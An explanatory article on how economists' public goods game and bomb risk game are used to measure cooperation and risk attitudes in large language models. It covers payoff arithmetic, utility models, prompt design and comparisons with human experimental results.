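# The public goods game and the bomb risk game as tests of cooperation and risk-taking in language models

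## The rules of the two games and how a language model plays them

The public goods game and the bomb risk game are short experiments that economists use to study cooperation and attitudes to risk, respectively. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put into a shared pot that benefits all of them. In the bomb risk game, a single player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, knowing that one box hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Both games were made for human players, but Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave them to two versions of ChatGPT in *A Turing Test*, and other researchers have since given them to newer large language models.

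Researchers have language models play these games for largely practical reasons. Mei, Xie and colleagues, in *AI Behavioral Science*, write that people now rely on AI for advice, teaching, prescribing and managing, among other things. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) adds negotiation tools and assistants in which several models work together. A model in such a job will sometimes have to weigh one party's gain against the group's, or a safe option against a riskier one with a better average result. Researchers observe what the model does because they can't predict its choices just from how it was trained. Developers train it to predict the next word of a text and then to produce replies that human raters rank highly, and as Mei and colleagues point out, neither step gives it a definite objective for playing a game.

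The two games complement each other because the public goods game involves other players and the bomb risk game involves chance, but neither involves both. In the public goods game, a player has to guess what the others will do, but once everyone has chosen, the payoffs are fixed. In the bomb risk game, the player's choice affects nobody else's payoff, so neither generosity nor mistrust can explain it.

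### The public goods game

In the version of the public goods game that models most often play, four players each start with an endowment of $20. Each player contributes between $0 and $20, without knowing what the others are doing, and keeps the rest. Every player then receives half of the total contributed, including players who contributed nothing.

Suppose the four contribute $20, $10, $5 and $0. The pot holds $35, and each of them gets $17.50 from it.

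| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the pot | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $0 | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $17.50 | $27.50 |
| C | $5 | $15 | $17.50 | $32.50 |
| D | $0 | $20 | $17.50 | $37.50 |

Player D contributes nothing and ends with the most money, which economists call free riding. Player A contributes everything and ends with less than the original $20. If all four had contributed everything, the pot would have held $80 and each would have left with $40, more than D gets in the table. If all four had contributed nothing, each would have left with $20.

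Each of the four players receives half of the total, rather than a share of one half, so the pot pays out twice what went in. Each contributed dollar returns 50 cents to its contributor, which is called the marginal return, and $2 to the group as a whole. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) words the rule differently. In its prompt, the experimenter multiplies the contributions by some number and splits the result equally among four participants. With a multiplier of 2, this is the same game.

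The numbers vary between experiments, which matters when comparing results. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models get 10 points in each of 20 rounds, and the multiplier is 1.6. With two models playing, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to its contributor. Giving half the endowment is therefore a smaller sacrifice than in the $20 game, because the giver loses 0.2 of each unit contributed instead of 0.5.

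Economists developed experiments of this kind to test a theory about goods that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) points out that theories of free riding predict few contributors and small contributions, yet millions of people give sizeable sums to the Red Cross and public broadcasting. In the laboratory, experimenters can set the incentives exactly. They usually use groups of four to ten people and set the marginal return on contributions low enough that a player who cares only about money should contribute nothing, even though the group would earn most if everybody contributed everything. The theory then has to explain any contributions people make.

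Andreoni's subjects played in groups of five with 60 tokens each. A token they kept was worth one cent, and a token they contributed was worth half a cent to every member of the group, the same marginal return as in the $20 game. A computer reshuffled the groups for each of the ten rounds so that nobody could build a reputation, and choices stayed confidential. The instructions used the neutral terms "Individual Exchange" and "Group Exchange" because economists worry that livelier wording brings in feelings the experiment is not about.

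The standard prompt for models is worded less neutrally. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists neutral wording among the principles of good human experiments, but the pot in its public goods prompt is a "water cleaning project". A model might contribute partly because the cause is clean water, a reason that would not apply to a Group Exchange.

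### The bomb risk game

In the bomb risk game, one of 100 boxes, chosen at random, contains a bomb. The player chooses how many boxes to open, from 0 to 100, and opens them all at once. The player earns one point (a dollar, in the usual prompt) for each box opened, or nothing if one of them contains the bomb.

A player who opens 30 boxes has a 70% chance of avoiding the bomb and earning 30 points, and a 30% chance of hitting it and earning nothing. A player who opens 60 boxes could earn 60 points, but has only a 40% chance of doing so. Each additional box adds one point to the possible prize and one percentage point to the risk of earning nothing. Opening all 100 boxes guarantees zero, as does opening none. The average payoff is highest at 50 boxes, so a risk-neutral player would open 50. Opening fewer suggests risk aversion, and opening more suggests risk seeking.

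*The “bomb” risk elicitation task* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) introduced the game as a simple way to measure people's attitudes to risk. The subjects, mostly students in Jena, Germany, saw a square of ten by ten boxes and earned 10 euro cents for every box they collected. In one version, the subject named the number of boxes to collect, which can be done with pencil and paper. In the other, a computer collected one box per second until the subject pressed a stop button. In both versions, the experimenters drew the bomb's position only after the subject had finished, so the bomb couldn't interrupt the collecting. If it had gone off as soon as a player reached it, someone who meant to collect 60 boxes might have been stopped at box 12, and the experimenters wouldn't have learned how many boxes that player meant to collect.

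Crosetto and Filippin claimed several other advantages for their design. It requires little skill with numbers and only one decision, and it detects risk-seeking as readily as risk aversion. It also avoids the effects of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. No choice in the game guarantees a positive sum, so players have no safe amount to regard as already won and no reason to see a bad draw as a loss. Language models play the version in which the player names a number, which needs no screen or stop button.

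### Putting a game to a model

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In chat systems, the prompt usually consists of a system prompt, which sets the model's role and general instructions, and a user message, which contains the question.

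For both games, Wang and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They proposed the game in a short user message, then sent a second message with the rules, a worked example, and a request for one number inside double square brackets, so that a computer could extract it from the reply. In the public goods example, the player contributes $12. The player in the bomb example opens 60 boxes and hits the bomb, and the prompt includes no example of a player who wins.

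The same prompt can produce different numbers, so researchers repeat the question in many separate sessions with no shared memory and report how often each number came up. Mei and colleagues collected 30 valid answers from each chatbot for the public goods game and 80 for the bomb game. Wang and colleagues collected 100 for each. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses the same procedure with newer systems. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, completed 100 trials of each of three risk tasks.

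How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. If z_i is the model's score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Imagine that only two answers are in play, "10" with a score of 2 and "20" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "10" about 73% of the time. At 0.3 it does so about 97% of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top-scoring answer wins every time, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The model's scores are the same throughout; only the spread of its answers has changed.

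Wang and colleagues ran each model at its default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3's answers are more uniform than GPT-4o's, its lower temperature could be part of the reason. Mei and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for both of their chatbots, which avoids this problem.

How a model responds to the rules of a game also depends on its training. A base model has had only the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given the rules of a game, it might write more rules. An instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, has had further training on instructions and dialogues, often with human ratings of its replies, so that it answers the question. Nearly all the published results concern instruction-tuned models. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism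 in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where "Instruct" refers to this further training.

A reasoning model goes through a further training stage, usually reinforcement learning, in which it learns to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. This could make a large difference in these two games, because the model can work out that 50 boxes give the best average payoff, or that a contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to the contributor, before it commits to a number. Its choice may then reflect its arithmetic as much as any leaning towards caution or generosity.

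Researchers can also use the system prompt to give the model a persona, such as a mathematician, a legislator or an elderly person. Wang and colleagues advise against personas unless the research question calls for them, and their baseline results use none. However, even "You are a helpful assistant" assigns a kind of role, and mentioning helpfulness before a game about sharing may not be neutral.

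Some replies contain no usable number because the model refuses, ignores the requested format or names an amount outside the allowed range. Wang and colleagues quote a refusal from earlier work in which the model wrote that it was "not capable of making decisions on my own". Researchers usually discard such replies and keep asking until they have enough valid ones. This is harmless when refusals are rare, but when they are common, the published distribution describes only the sessions in which the model gave a valid answer. Only four of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many answers were invalid.

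### Fictitious payoffs and a single subject

Unlike the people in these experiments, a language model is not paid. Andreoni's subjects took home an average of $8.68 in cash, so that being generous in the game would cost them real money. A model that contributes $20 gives up nothing. In the single-decision version there are usually no other players either, only a sentence in the prompt about "3 others". Wang and colleagues' prompt also announced three rounds, although they analysed only the first. Experimental economists have a strict rule against deceiving human subjects, and it is not clear that such a prompt would satisfy it.

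Wang and colleagues doubt that the lack of real payment matters. They argue that payment exists to keep people honest about their preferences, and a model may have no preferences of its own to misreport. They tested this on another task, in which a model splits 100 points between two investments 25 times and the researchers score the consistency of its choices from 0 to 1. Removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.004. Making the imaginary returns a thousand times larger lowered the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.980 to 0.802. These results measure only consistency, so they don't show whether a model would contribute less, or open fewer boxes, if something were really at stake for it. The evidence on real versus imaginary payment is mixed for people too, so the absence of money is a reason to be cautious about the comparison but doesn't prove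 that it fails.

The second difference is in what the spread of the answers measures. If a thousand people each play once, the spread measures how much people differ from one another (between-subject variation), whereas if one model plays a thousand times, it measures how much that model's own answers vary (within-subject variation). Mei and colleagues state that their chatbots supply only within-subject variation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) makes the same point and adds that human answers tend to cluster around several different values, a sign of distinct groups of people, while a model's answers usually cluster around one.

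A narrow spread in a model's answers does not show that it behaves unlike a person. One person asked the same question a hundred times might be just as predictable, and experimenters who ask each person once cannot tell. Running more sessions measures one model's behavior under one prompt more precisely, but it does not add subjects. If each model counts as one subject, the 600 model trials per task in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* come from six subjects, while the human trials used for comparison come from 100. Even a single model can change, because companies update their systems under the same name. Mei and colleagues found that different snapshots of the same chatbot could answer the same question differently, and they recommend naming the exact snapshot tested.

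## What a choice in each game reveals in theory

A player who cares only about their own money should contribute $0 in the public goods game. If they are also indifferent to risk, they should open 50 boxes in the bomb game. Researchers interpret other choices as signs of generosity or caution, for example. How well a single choice supports such an interpretation depends on the game's payoffs, and a choice of half the allowed range is the hardest to interpret.

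### Payoffs in the public goods game

Suppose there are n players, each with an endowment e. If player i contributes c_i, the contributions add up to C, and the marginal return is m, then player i ends with

π_i = e − c_i + m × C.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses an equivalent formula in its experiments with language models, writing the marginal return m as α/n, where α is the pot's multiplier. The multiplier must lie between 1 and n, so m lies between 1/n and 1.

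Contributing one more dollar changes a player's own payoff by m − 1, which is a loss when m is below 1. This change doesn't depend on what the other players contribute, so a selfish player does best by contributing nothing. The same dollar changes the group's total payoff by nm − 1, which is a gain when m is above 1/n. When m is between 1/n and 1, the group therefore does best if everyone contributes everything, even though each player loses money on every dollar they contribute.

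With four players, the limits are 0.25 and 1. At the usual return of 0.5, which lies between them, a player who contributes $1 loses 50 cents, while the group's total rises by $1. The table gives the payoffs for an endowment of $20. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the case in the table's second row to explain the game.

| Contributions | The player ends with | Each of the others ends with |
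|---|---|---|
| All four give $20 | $40 | $40 |
| All four give $10 | $30 | $30 |
| Nobody gives anything | $20 | $20 |
| The player gives $0, the others $20 each | $50 | $30 |
| The player gives $20, the others $0 | $10 | $30 |

A player who keeps the $20 instead of giving it earns $10 more, whatever the others do. Keeping it raises the payoff from $40 to $50 if the others give everything, and from $10 to $20 if they give nothing.

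This also rules out risk aversion as an explanation for low contributions. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that GPT-4 contributes little because it avoids the risk of investing. In the $20 game, a player who gives c dollars ends with 20 − 0.5c, plus half of whatever the others give. Only the others' contributions are uncertain, and the player's own contribution does not affect them. Giving all $20 therefore loses $10 for certain and adds no risk, so a selfish player gives nothing whether or not they dislike risk.

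Repeating the game a known number of times gives selfish players no reason to contribute if they all know that the others are selfish too. Nobody gives in the last round, so nobody has a reason to build goodwill in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a selfish player can profit from giving if the others are more cooperative. Suppose each of the other three always gives the average of what their co-players gave in the previous round. An extra dollar in the first round costs the player 50 cents. In the second round each of the others gives about 33 cents more, which returns 50 cents to the player. In the third they still give about 22 cents more each, which returns another 33 cents, so the player gains about 33 cents overall. Wang and colleagues announced three rounds in their prompt, so a model could contribute in the first round to profit later rather than out of generosity.

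### The social weight

To describe players who also care about others, Mei and colleagues use a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the player values it:

utility = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × one other player's payoff.

The social weight b is 1 for a purely selfish player and 0 for one who cares only about the other person. At 0.5 the two payoffs count equally.

In the $20 game, each contributed dollar lowers the player's own payoff by 50 cents and raises the other player's by 50 cents. It therefore changes the player's utility by −0.5b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 − b, which is the same for every dollar. A player with b below 0.5 should give all $20, and a player with b above 0.5 should give nothing. An amount in between, such as $10, is optimal only when b is exactly 0.5, and then every contribution from $0 to $20 is equally good.

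It is hard to estimate b reliably from this game because every contribution has the same utility at b = 0.5. One of Mei and colleagues' methods calculates, for each possible b, how far a player's choices fall short of the highest utility available, and then selects the b with the smallest shortfall. At b = 0.5 the shortfall is zero whether the player always gives $0, always gives $20 or picks amounts at random. Mei and colleagues report an error of zero, to two decimal places, at b = 0.5 in this game for people and for both chatbots.

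Their second method allows for noise by assuming that a player chooses each contribution with a probability proportional to exp(utility), the same form that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. At b = 0.5, all contributions are equally likely and average $10. Lowering b makes larger contributions more likely, and raising it does the opposite. In this game, the estimate of b therefore only restates the average contribution. A player who gives $10 every time gets b = 0.5, as does one who alternates between $0 and $20. The estimates for people and both chatbots all lie between 0.46 and 0.53, which shows little more than that their average contributions were close to half the endowment.

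Mei and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that at b = 0.5 how a total is divided makes no difference, which also affects games where a player splits a fixed sum with one partner.

The meaning of b also depends on whose payoffs the formula includes. With one other player, b = 0.5 describes someone who wants to maximise the combined payoff of two people. But the game has four players, and someone who wanted to maximise the total for all four would give everything. If the second term used the sum of the other three payoffs, each contributed dollar would change utility by −0.5b + 1.5(1 − b), or 1.5 − 2b. The player would then give everything for any b below 0.75, so full contribution can fit quite different weights.

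### Reasons for giving about half

Changing the shape of the utility function can make an intermediate contribution the best one. Mei and colleagues also try a version with square roots:

utility = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √other's payoff)².

The square root is concave, meaning it rises more slowly as the payoff grows, so an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to the player who has less.

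Suppose a player expects each of the others to give g dollars. If the player gives c dollars, they end with 20 − 0.5c + 1.5g, and each of the others ends with 20 + 0.5c + 0.5g. These two payoffs add to 40 + 2g whatever the player gives, so changing c only shifts money between the two payoffs. With equal weights, the square-root formula is highest when the payoffs are equal, which happens when c = g. For example, a player who expects $10 from each of the others should give $10.

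This result is sensitive to b. With the same expectation, a player with b = 0.52 should give about $5, and one with b = 0.48 about $15. Outside the range from roughly 0.46 to 0.54, the best choice is again to give nothing or everything. A concave utility can therefore explain contributions near half only for players who weigh themselves and others almost equally.

Economists also call matching the expected contribution of others conditional cooperation, and it doesn't require this particular formula. A player might be willing to give as much as the others but dislike being taken advantage of. In that case, a contribution of $10 reflects both a belief about the others and a response to that belief. Someone who expects the others to give $10 and matches it contributes the same amount as someone who expects $20 and gives half. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask what the player expects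 and what they would give for each possible contribution by the others.

Beliefs can even lead a selfish player to give everything. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) analyses players who think that others are likely to choose as they do. Let s be the probability that a given co-player makes the same choice as the player, and assume that otherwise the co-player decides independently. Each contributed dollar then comes with an expected 3s dollars from the other three, so it returns 0.5 × (1 + 3s) to the player. This exceeds the dollar's cost when s is above one third. In general, the threshold is

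(n − α) / (α(n − 1)),

where α is the multiplier, 2 in this game. Below the threshold the best choice is to give nothing, and above it to give everything.

The players choose separately, so one player's contribution does not cause the others to contribute, but the calculation treats it as evidence of what they will do. Ordinary game theory does not allow this. A probability above one third may be unrealistic for strangers. Copies of the same language model have a much better reason to expect matching choices. A model that believed it was playing against copies of itself could therefore contribute even if it did not care about their payoffs.

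A player may also contribute $10 because of a norm, such as "give a fair share" or "do your part", without considering the marginal return. Or the player may be confused. Goeree et al. (2002) list confusion and error alongside altruism and reciprocity as plausible causes of contributions, and note that researchers had reached no consensus. Confusion may account for as much as half of people's contributions, according to both Andreoni and *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*.

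Errors are especially misleading in the public goods game because the selfish choice, giving nothing, is at the bottom of the range. A selfish player who makes a mistake can only give too much, which looks like generosity. A player who picks amounts at random gives $10 on average and appears quite cooperative.

### Average payoffs and the risk exponent in the bomb game

A player who opens k boxes has a probability of (100 − k)/100 of avoiding the bomb and earning k points. The average payoff is therefore

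k(100 − k)/100.

In the bomb risk game, the average payoff peaks at 25 points when the player opens 50 boxes and falls symmetrically on either side. After k boxes, opening one more changes the average by (99 − 2k)/100 points. The first box adds 0.99 points, the fiftieth adds 0.01, and the fifty-first subtracts 0.01.

The average payoff therefore changes little near its peak. Opening anywhere from 40 to 60 boxes yields at least 24 points on average, so missing the best choice by ten boxes lowers the average payoff by at most 4%. The risk changes much more. Opening 40 boxes gives a 60% chance of 40 points, while opening 60 gives a 40% chance of 60 points, though both average 24. A slight dislike of risk or a little carelessness is enough to move someone from 50 boxes to 40.

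To turn a choice into a measure of risk attitude, Crosetto and Filippin assume that a player values x points at x^r, where r is the risk exponent. Opening no boxes or hitting the bomb is worth zero. The expected utility of k boxes is

(100 − k)/100 × k^r.

As k increases, the prize becomes more valuable and the chance of winning it shrinks. The two effects cancel out when r/k = 1/(100 − k), which gives the best choice:

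k = 100r/(1 + r).

Solving for r gives r = k/(100 − k), which equals the odds the player accepts of hitting the bomb. A risk-neutral player, with r = 1, opens 50 boxes. The table converts four choices of k to r, and its last column gives the factor by which a player's utility rises when a prize doubles.

| Boxes opened | Chance of winning | Average payoff | Risk exponent r | Utility of a doubled prize |
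|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 86% | 12.04 points | 0.16 | 1.12 times |
| 35 | 65% | 22.75 points | 0.54 | 1.45 times |
| 50 | 50% | 25 points | 1 | 2 times |
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 points | 99 | over 10^29 times |

Players can only open whole boxes, so each choice corresponds to a range of exponents. Crosetto and Filippin give 0.527 to 0.55 for 35 boxes and 0.981 to 1.02 for 50. The ranges are much wider at the top of the scale, where 99 boxes is the best choice for any exponent of about 68.3 or more.

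Taken literally, an exponent of 68.3 means that a player would turn down a guaranteed 92 points for a 1% chance of 99. Someone who opens 99 boxes is at least as likely to have misunderstood the game as to have such an extreme taste for risk. They may have noticed that 99 of the 100 boxes are safe and decided to open 99, without realising that they would almost certainly pick up the bomb.

Crosetto and Filippin treated choices of 0, 1 and 100 boxes as inconsistent and removed them from their data. Choices of 0 and 100 are hard to defend because they always earn nothing. But opening one box has the same average payoff as opening 99, which is 0.99 points, and it is the best choice for an extremely risk-averse player. Excluding it is a judgement about what counts as a mistake, and researchers who judge differently will report different averages.

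The exponent also depends on the assumed utility formula, x^r. Under this formula, doubling each box's value from one dollar to two multiplies the utility of every choice by the same factor, so the best number of boxes stays the same. But Crosetto and Filippin found that people's choices changed when the stakes were higher, so x^r is only an approximation even for people.

The game also cannot separate a player's attitude to winnings from their treatment of probabilities. Crosetto and Filippin leave distorted probabilities out of their analysis, but suppose a player is pessimistic about the draw and squares the chance of winning before using it, treating a 70% chance as 49%. If this player values points at face value, with r = 1, the best choice is about 33 boxes. A player who treats probabilities correctly but cares little about large prizes, with r = 0.5, also opens about 33.

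### The midpoint problem

Half of the range is an obvious answer in both games. A player who doesn't know what to do, or doesn't want to think about it, may well say $10 or 50 boxes.

In the bomb game, opening 50 boxes is both the middle of the scale and the choice with the highest expected payoff, so someone who opens 50 may be risk-neutral or may have picked the middle. A language model can also reach 50 by treating the prompt as a probability exercise and maximizing k(100 − k)/100, or by recalling the textbook answer from its training data. Random choices also average 50 boxes, which makes a group of guessers look risk-neutral.

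In the public goods game, by contrast, neither simple theory predicts the midpoint of $10, since selfishness leads to $0 and concern for the group's total leads to $20. Several more complicated theories do fit $10, including conditional cooperation, a concave utility with nearly equal weights, and a norm of giving a fair share. A model that picks $10 only because it is the midpoint could easily be mistaken for one that follows any of these.

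At least one older model, GPT-3.5, may favor middle options whatever the game, so a choice of 50 boxes by a model like this would be weak evidence of risk neutrality. Huang and colleagues had ten copies of GPT-3.5 play a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the first round, the copies consistently chose 50 or a number close to it, even though the target is about 33 if everyone says 50. In another game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is only enjoyable when it isn't too crowded. GPT-3.5 went about half the time, however many people the bar could hold.

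The worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, the example player contributes $12 or opens 60 boxes, both a little above half. A model that stays near these examples will also be near the midpoint, so its answers will look moderately cooperative and roughly risk-neutral.

Uniformly random choices and a fixed answer of 50 have the same average, but the full distribution of answers distinguishes them. If a model chooses 50 every time, the distribution doesn't show why, because calculation, recall and a habit of picking the middle would all produce the same result.

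### Versions that separate the explanations

A better approach is to change the rules so that the competing explanations lead to different choices. In the bomb game, the simplest change is to add a second bomb. A player who opens k boxes then avoids both bombs with probability (100 − k)(99 − k)/9900. Opening 33 boxes gives the highest average payoff, 14.7 points, compared with 12.4 for opening 50. A risk-neutral player who calculates correctly should drop from 50 boxes to 33, while one who picks the middle or recalls the usual answer should stay at 50. A risk-averse player who opened 35 boxes with one bomb should open about 21 with two.

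Letting the player open at most 60 of the 100 boxes would separate a player who always picks the middle from one who makes the best choice, because the midpoint would be 30 and the best choice would still be 50. Making the board larger would be less useful. Crosetto and Filippin ran a version with 400 boxes for their human subjects, but the best choice in that version is 200, which is again half of the range. A larger board could therefore expose a player who repeats the number 50, but not one who always picks the middle.

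None of these changes can distinguish a risk-neutral model from one that treats the game as a mathematics problem, because in every version both will choose the option with the highest average payoff.

Changing the marginal return in the public goods game can serve the same purpose as adding a bomb in the bomb risk game. The table shows how much five kinds of player would contribute in a single round where four players have $20 each.

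| Player | Return of 0.2 | Return of 0.5 | Return of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises own payoff | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| Maximises the group's total | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Wants to finish ahead of the others | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Recalls that the textbook answer is zero | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Picks the midpoint | $10 | $10 | $10 |

At a return of 0.2, each contributed dollar pays the group only 80 cents. If everybody gave everything, each player would end with $16 instead of $20. A wish to make the group richer therefore can't explain a contribution. The player might value other people's money far above their own, but with one other player in the utility function, b, the weight on the player's own payoff, would have to be below 0.2. Confusion, a habit of giving or a tendency to pick the midpoint would be a more likely explanation.

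A return of 1.5 makes contributing profitable for the giver, whatever the others do. Selfish and generous players should both give all $20, so a smaller contribution suggests that the player has not understood the rules or has some other aim, such as finishing ahead of the others. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so a player who gives less than another always finishes ahead of them by the difference in their contributions. This version is also a good test of whether models that contribute nothing in the standard game have worked out the selfish choice or only memorised it. Only a model that has worked it out should switch to $20.

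Changing the return within the usual limits is less revealing, because a selfish player should still give nothing and a player who maximises the group's total should still give everything. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes four-player games with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A player loses more on each unit given as the return falls, so comparing these games can show whether a model responds to the size of that loss.

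Such tests also depend on careful wording. In Affonso's description of the rules, the experimenter multiplies the total contributions by the marginal return and then shares the result equally. Under those rules, a return of 0.8 would give each of the four players only 0.2 per token contributed, so contributing would leave the group worse off. But Affonso lists full contribution as the best outcome for the group, which is true only if each player receives 0.8 per token contributed.

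Huang and colleagues have already tested models at marginal returns below the lower limit, where contributions leave the group worse off. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds with 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. With ten players, these multipliers give marginal returns from 0 to 0.4, and the lower limit is 0.1. GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts at every setting, even when the multiplier was 0 and every contributed token was lost. Huang and colleagues conclude that it did not understand the rules. Its contributions in the standard game, where the multiplier is 2, are therefore poor evidence of altruism.

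Two stronger models behaved differently. Huang and colleagues score contributions on a scale where 100 means giving nothing. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 93 and 96 at multipliers from 0 to 2, and 83 at a multiplier of 4, so it gave little until it stood to lose less on each unit contributed. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 100 at every setting, which is the correct selfish choice each time but also what a model would do if it had memorised the answer. The highest return to a player was 0.4 per unit contributed, so the experiment never included a case where a selfish player should contribute.

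To separate conditional cooperation from the other explanations, the experimenter has to control what the player believes. If the experimenter states that the others have each given $0, $10 or $20, a conditional cooperator should give more when the others have given more, and a player who maximises the group's total should give $20 each time. Repeated games make this harder. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, point out that experimenters usually show players both their groupmates' decisions and their own earnings. Players who give less over time may be responding to selfish partners, or may be learning from their earnings that giving loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin therefore separated the two kinds of information in their experiment.

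In one version of the game, Andreoni removed the opportunity to be kind by paying subjects fixed amounts according to how their earnings ranked within the group. The total prize money was the same whatever they did, so contributing could not make the group richer, and it lowered the contributor's rank. A subject who understood these rules had no reason to contribute, either for personal gain or to increase the group's earnings.

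## What people do in the two games

People playing a public goods game for the first time contribute about half of their endowment on average. In the bomb risk game, they open slightly fewer than 50 boxes on average. Both averages are close to the midpoint, but individuals vary widely.

### First contributions and their decline

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) surveyed the early experiments. In a game like the $20 one but with $5 endowments, the four players together would generally contribute 40% to 60% of their money. Some people give nothing, some everything, and some an amount in between.

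Contributions in the public goods game usually fall when people play several rounds. Ledyard reports an experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott in which groups, mostly of ten people, earned 50% of the maximum payoff in the first round and 9% in the fifth.

How far contributions fall depends on the marginal return. In a 1984 experiment that Ledyard examines closely, Isaac, Walker and Thomas had groups of four or ten people play ten rounds at a return of 0.3 or 0.75. The table shows the share of the endowment the groups contributed.

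| Marginal return | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43% | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 67% | 57% | 58% |

The difference is consistent with generosity, because each dollar given costs the giver 70 cents at the lower return and 25 cents at the higher one. It is also consistent with error, because people are slower to notice a mistake that costs them little.

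Group size mattered only at the lower return of 0.3, where groups of four contributed 19% on average and groups of ten contributed 33%. At that return, a contributed token was worth 1.2 tokens to a group of four and 3 tokens to a group of ten, so the larger groups had more to gain. The results were noisy. Contributions in a single round ranged from 0% to 83% of the endowment, and experienced groups of ten gave slightly more in their first round at a return of 0.3 than at 0.75.

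Letting players talk also raises contributions substantially. In an experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee, contributions were 31% when players could not communicate and 71% when they could discuss the decision.

A later meta-analysis of 27 experiments, covering 711 groups, found that people contribute more when the marginal return is higher, when they can communicate, when groups keep the same members, and when the game is worded positively. People contribute less if they are experienced players or if they first have to say what they expect the others to give. This last effect is a problem for experimenters, who need to know people's expectations to interpret their contributions.

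These results limit which human figures a model can be compared with. A model that makes a single decision at a return of 0.5 should be compared with people's first-round contributions at a similar return. Comparing it with an average over ten rounds would make it look more generous than it is.

### Conditional cooperation

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how much people would give at each level of giving by others. In Zurich, 44 students, none of them studying economics, played once in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

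The students had a reason to take both tasks seriously, because their ordinary contribution or any row of their table could end up costing them money. In each group, a die roll picked one person whose table would count, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. The experimenters averaged those three contributions, and the fourth person contributed the amount in the matching row of their table.

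Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Four of them matched the others exactly, while most of the rest tended to keep more for themselves. Only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Thirteen students were free riders who entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

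The ordinary contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, or 33.5% of the endowment. Even the free riders gave 2 tokens on average. They could not have profited by encouraging the fourth player to give more. If that player matched the average of the other three, an extra token would raise the fourth contribution by a third of a token and return only about 0.53 tokens to the person who gave it. Some of these students either were more generous than their tables suggest or made a mistake.

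The tendency to give a little less than others can explain why contributions decline. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave on average in the previous round, contributions that start at $10 each fall to $8 in the second round, $6.40 in the third and about $1.34 in the tenth, even though the group has no free riders. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) also traces the decline to people who are willing to cooperate but want to give less than others do.

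*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that other researchers have replicated the Zurich findings. It explains that the findings matter for theory because people who gave purely out of altruism, or for the pleasure of giving, would contribute the same amount whatever the others did. The mix of types varies from place to place. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2009 experiment in Russia by Herrmann and Thöni, who found a similar share of conditional cooperators to the one in Zurich but a different distribution of the other types.

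### Paying to punish free riders

In the standard game, a conditional cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts everyone else. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added a second stage in which players saw each other's individual contributions and could pay to reduce another player's earnings.

People punished free riders heavily, even though they had to pay to do so and got no material benefit from it. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more punishment they received. A selfish player would never pay to punish, so free riders who expected everyone to be selfish would not fear punishment. The threat nevertheless raised contributions considerably, and in some groups almost everyone came to contribute nearly everything.

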